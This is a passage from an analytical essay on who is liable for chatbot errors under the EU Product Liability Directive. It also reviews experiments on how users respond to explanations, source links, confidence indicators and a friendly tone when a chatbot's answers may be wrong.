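The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect that is likely but too hard to prove because of technical complexity.

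The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, damage to reputation or breaches of privacy, so Moffatt, Walters and Holmen would have to rely on other laws. A patient injured by a chatbot's invented dose would have a better chance, but even this is uncertain because, according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. A company could argue that a false answer is information, like an error in an e-book. The patient would reply that software that keeps producing such answers is itself defective.

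People with other kinds of loss generally have to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make this easier in cases involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Whether liability prevents errors

One objection to the accountability view is that compensation comes after the harm. Moffatt waited 15 months for about C$650, and no payment restores a patient's health. Defenders reply that the prospect of paying changes what companies build. Opponents of liability often warn that it would slow developers down, and Ryan answers that it is meant to make them more cautious. Ryan cites carmakers, which have accepted responsibility for their self-driving vehicles and introduced strong quality checks in testing.

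There is some evidence of this effect in chatbots. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was in fact the whistleblower in the case. Users later found that ChatGPT broke off any reply that was about to include his name. Legal pressure had led to a filter that blocked the falsehood without improving the model's knowledge. The filter also blocked true statements about Hood and about anyone else with the same name.

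The pressure is also weak when few people claim compensation. Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly promises refunds to 1,000 customers a year, who lose $600 each. A checking system that costs $200,000 would prevent $600,000 of losses. But if only one customer in 20 claims, the airline expects to pay $30,000, so it saves money by not fixing the chatbot. Hallucinations make this worse than most defects do, because many people they mislead never find out.

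Disclaimers are another difficulty because they let a company pass the work of checking to its users. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are true. Such a notice still helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters. Whether it should protect a company depends on how the company markets its product. A warning is fair on a tool sold for drafting ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with advertising the same tool as a source of medical or legal answers. EU law is stricter for the harms it covers. Companies can't use contract terms to exclude liability under the directive, and its preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

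Even under good liability rules, users still have to judge the answers they get. Defenders of this view can accept that, since people who trust a hospital still ask questions about their treatment. But the rules can affect how much evidence users have. Where a claimant must prove fault, a company that measures its chatbot's error rate and doesn't fix the errors creates evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to measure. Strict liability removes much of that incentive, because the company is liable whether or not it knew about the errors. Bryson's proposal goes further by making developers prove their diligence, so a company with no test results would lose its case.

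## Whether users' trust responds to these signals

Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for a false answer whether or not Moffatt could have spotted the error. Under the other four views, however, users' responses matter: a low error rate, a confidence score, a link or an explanation prevents a mistake only if it leads people to believe right answers more or wrong answers less. Even a perfectly accurate signal can fail to do this, because people may ignore or misread it.

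### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually show people questions with a chatbot's answers, some of which the researchers know to be wrong, and count how often people agree with the right answers and with the wrong ones. This lets them measure overreliance (agreeing with a wrong answer), appropriate reliance (agreeing with a right answer) and underreliance (rejecting a right answer).

The total number of questions users get right doesn't show whether they can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a new feature raises users' agreement with the chatbot from 70% to 80% for right and wrong answers alike. Users now rely on the chatbot more, but they are no better at telling which answers are right. If the chatbot is usually right, they will get more questions right overall, but they will also accept more of its errors.

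Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is easier than observing what they do, but the two methods measure different things. In a review described by Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting a source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). They found that researchers often conflate the three.

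### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured reliance directly. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether the reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations. "Explanation" here means a justification, so the experiment doesn't test accounts of how a model works inside.

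| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When nothing was added to the answers, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible.

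Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

Which combination works best depends on how often the assistant is right, and Theta was right only half the time. Adding an explanation to the links gains 6.5 correct decisions for every 100 right answers and loses 8.7 for every 100 wrong ones, so it improves users' overall accuracy only if the assistant is right more than 57% of the time. If people responded the same way to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with both features and 69% with links alone. But with both features they would also accept 77% of its errors, instead of 68%. The explanation might therefore be the wrong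 choice for a tool that recommends drug doses, even if it improves overall accuracy.

When Theta was wrong, links also made people more confident, on average, in whatever final answer they chose, even though fewer of them accepted the false one. They rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 with nothing added.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Even after opening a link, they got these questions wrong 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

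Some people reacted to the links without reading them. In comments afterwards, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. But the researchers had attached links to right and wrong answers equally often, so a missing link didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One, for example, put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers that had explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. None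 of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small slip would also lead people to reject a right answer.

In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. This is a problem for the view that trust should follow faithful explanations, because even if developers could provide them, many users might not see how they differed from the explanations they already get.

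### What people make of confidence

A model's internal confidence can help identify doubtful answers even when its explanations don't convey that confidence to users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The researchers then compared how well people and models separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

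| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and also varied the length. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations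 and 0.57 with the shortest replies.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. That supports the confidence view, but the selection only simulates a model whose wording reliably matches its confidence. The participants had seen a model whose "I am sure" meant very little, and people who used a more reliable one for a month might learn to take its wording more seriously.

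Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who knows that an answer is doubtful may still not know the correct one. A person at home can search for it or ask someone, so confidence signals may be more useful there than in this experiment.

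Numbers cause a different problem, because people disagree about what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot with confidence indicators. The interviewees gave a label such as "85% confident" several conflicting meanings:

- There is an 85% chance that the answer is right.
- 85% of the answer is accurate.
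- 85% of the answer is based on the source it cites.
- The system has already checked the answer.

Only the first reading matches what researchers measure when they test calibration. On the second, an answer of 20 sentences contains about three false ones. The third is about grounding, and a grounded answer can still be false. The fourth gives people a reason not to check at all, and one interviewee concluded that answers marked as very confident didn't need checking. Several interviewees switched between readings within one interview. A perfectly calibrated score could therefore still mislead many of the people who see it.

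To measure the effect on a larger group, the researchers showed 5,151 American adults who use generative AI one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half of the conditions used wrong answers. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a drug for high blood pressure. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with confident or hesitant wording, or no indicator.

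The indicators had little effect. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Anyone who took the percentages at face value would have rated answers marked 85% much higher than those marked 30%, but percentages did not clearly work better than the other formats. People also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average, so a good signal could have helped them considerably. The experiment measured whether people respond to an indicator. It did not test whether an accurate one would improve their judgement, because right and wrong answers alike were shown with both high and low confidence.

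Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The confidence level still had some effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The first group may have had more trust to lose. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, since people judge a confident error harshly. But a model that understates its confidence is also badly calibrated, and would lead people to check answers that don't need checking.

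Medical answers received lower accuracy and trust ratings than the others, whatever the indicator. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers.

The two studies of confidence seem to conflict, since wording had a strong effect in one and indicators had a weak effect in the other. Their designs may explain the difference. Steyvers and colleagues gave each person 40 questions, so participants saw "I am sure" and "I am not sure" side by side and could adjust their estimates accordingly. Warren and colleagues gave each person one screenshot and nothing to compare it with. Regular users see many answers, which is closer to the first design, but they are seldom asked to estimate how accurate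 each one is.

### Friendly chatbots

A chatbot's tone affects what people believe, even though it doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. The assistant gave each of them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant wrote in a more conversational style.

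In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got the same answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Participants could question the chatbot further and search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

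The warm version of the chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with an even chance of accepting a false answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as warmth increasing overreliance. But their estimate for right answers is almost as large and only just misses statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people agree more with everything, much as explanations did in the experiment with Theta. The effect of warmth was also not statistically significant when they analysed all the answers together.

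A human manner can also make errors easier to forgive. In an online experiment, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that customers who saw a chatbot as more human were more satisfied with the service, and that this reduced the damage from hallucinations. They recommend that companies make their chatbots human-like. This is sensible advice for customer satisfaction, but annoyance at a false answer is one of the few things that might lead customers to check later answers.

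### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan and colleagues found that people mostly check a chatbot's answers out of habit, whereas much of the appeal of confidence scores is that people could check only the doubtful ones. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. They were not detectably more or less likely to visit websites when the chatbot's answer was wrong. They did visit websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, and less often if they said they trusted chatbots in general. But the researchers asked about trust only after the task, so some participants may have inferred their trust from what they had just done.

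Habits also look very different depending on how researchers measure them.

| Study | What counted as checking | Always | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | People's own reports | 38% | 11% |
| Warren and colleagues | People's own reports | 1% | 4% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Recorded visits to ordinary websites | 41% | 32% |
| Kim and colleagues | Recorded clicks on the links supplied | 15% | 61% |

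The two surveys found very different shares of people who say they always check. They used different questions and different samples: one recruited partly through a German university, and the other surveyed American AI users. In both, few people said they never check. Many more never checked when their behaviour was recorded, though only over four or six questions. People in the website study also had reasons to check that they lack at home, including a search button under every answer and a small payment for each question.

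A chatbot's links may matter less than the source-based view assumes. In the website study, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. People who wanted to check ran their own searches.

Those searches did not clearly help. Yazan and colleagues found no link between the number of ordinary websites people visited and how often they answered correctly, whereas people who opened links from Theta did better. This difference probably comes from the questions. Theta's links led to pages that mostly contained the right information. The six questions in the website study were difficult because online sources conflict or meet only some of the conditions, and the researchers took the wrong options from misleading search results. Search therefore works well for checking claims that reliable pages settle clearly, but poorly when many pages get the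 claim wrong.

Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the association was small and not statistically significant. This fits the evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes.

Products can make checking easier or even require it. Liao and Sundar gave some people a small icon warning that information might be wrong, some an optional button to verify it, and some a button they had to press before continuing. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. These people may already have been suspicious. All the information was false, so lower trust was always the right response, and the experiment can't show whether the buttons would help people tell true information from false or make them doubt everything.

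Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Letting people search the web may not be enough either. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people answering medical questions with an AI assistant could also do so. Searching made them more accurate, but they still did worse overall than people who had no AI.

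### After people discover an error

Everyday users seem to react less strongly to errors than participants in the screenshot experiment did. Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how experience with hallucinations had affected their trust in language models. Of these, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss of trust and 31% a large loss.

Many had changed how they used the models instead. One person had gone back to searching with Google, and another now used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool. A quarter said they decided whether to check an answer based on how much an error would matter. Some relied on intuition and checked only answers that seemed strange, which misses hallucinations that sound ordinary.

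These are people's own accounts, and some contradict themselves. A few participants said they always verified what a model wrote, then mentioned using its summaries without question. Seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey was enough to lower some people's trust. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust".

This finding may not conflict with the screenshot experiment, in which one error lowered ratings by 1.42 points out of 5. Participants in that experiment saw only one answer, so they had nothing else to judge the chatbot by. Someone who has checked 100 answers and found 90 of them right should lower their estimate of its accuracy only from 90% to about 89% after one more error. Both reactions could be reasonable. But people who never check will seldom discover an error, so their trust may stay the same however often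 the model is wrong.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreements

All the experiments used short tasks, and most used answers the researchers had prepared. The website study had a live chatbot, but its first answer to each question was also prepared. Where the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than the best current models are on ordinary questions. Such frequent errors make overreliance easy to measure, but they leave out the boredom that sets in when a system is nearly always right. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* suggests that this boredom could matter a great deal.

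The participants also had little to lose from a wrong answer about, say, Brazil's population. A paid volunteer who wants to finish has less reason to open a link than a patient deciding whether to take a drug. But people who know that researchers are watching may check more than usual. Participants opened sources 64% of the time in the study where they thought aloud, compared with 26% in the online experiment with Theta.

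These experiments also leave two of the views almost untested. None of them gave participants the chatbot's measured error rate, and participants in the Theta experiment did not know that the chatbot was right only half the time. The experiments also did not show participants an account of a model's internal workings or a warning from a probe.

A better experiment would follow people for months as they used a real chatbot for their own questions. Researchers would randomly assign them to see calibrated confidence scores, links, warnings from a probe, the model's error rate on the subject, or nothing extra. For each signal, another group would see a scrambled version, such as confidence scores shuffled between answers. If real and scrambled scores had the same effect, people would be responding to the presence of a number and not to its value. The researchers would record what people checked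 and what they finally did, then grade the chatbot's answers and count separately how often people relied on right and wrong ones. They would have to leave out medical and legal questions, where a scrambled score could do harm.

The main obstacle is sample size. If a signal lowers agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, as links did for Theta, researchers would need about 300 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, they would have to grade about 6,000 answers per group, and more if many of the answers went to the same people. This would be expensive for a university team, but a company with millions of users could collect the answers in a day.
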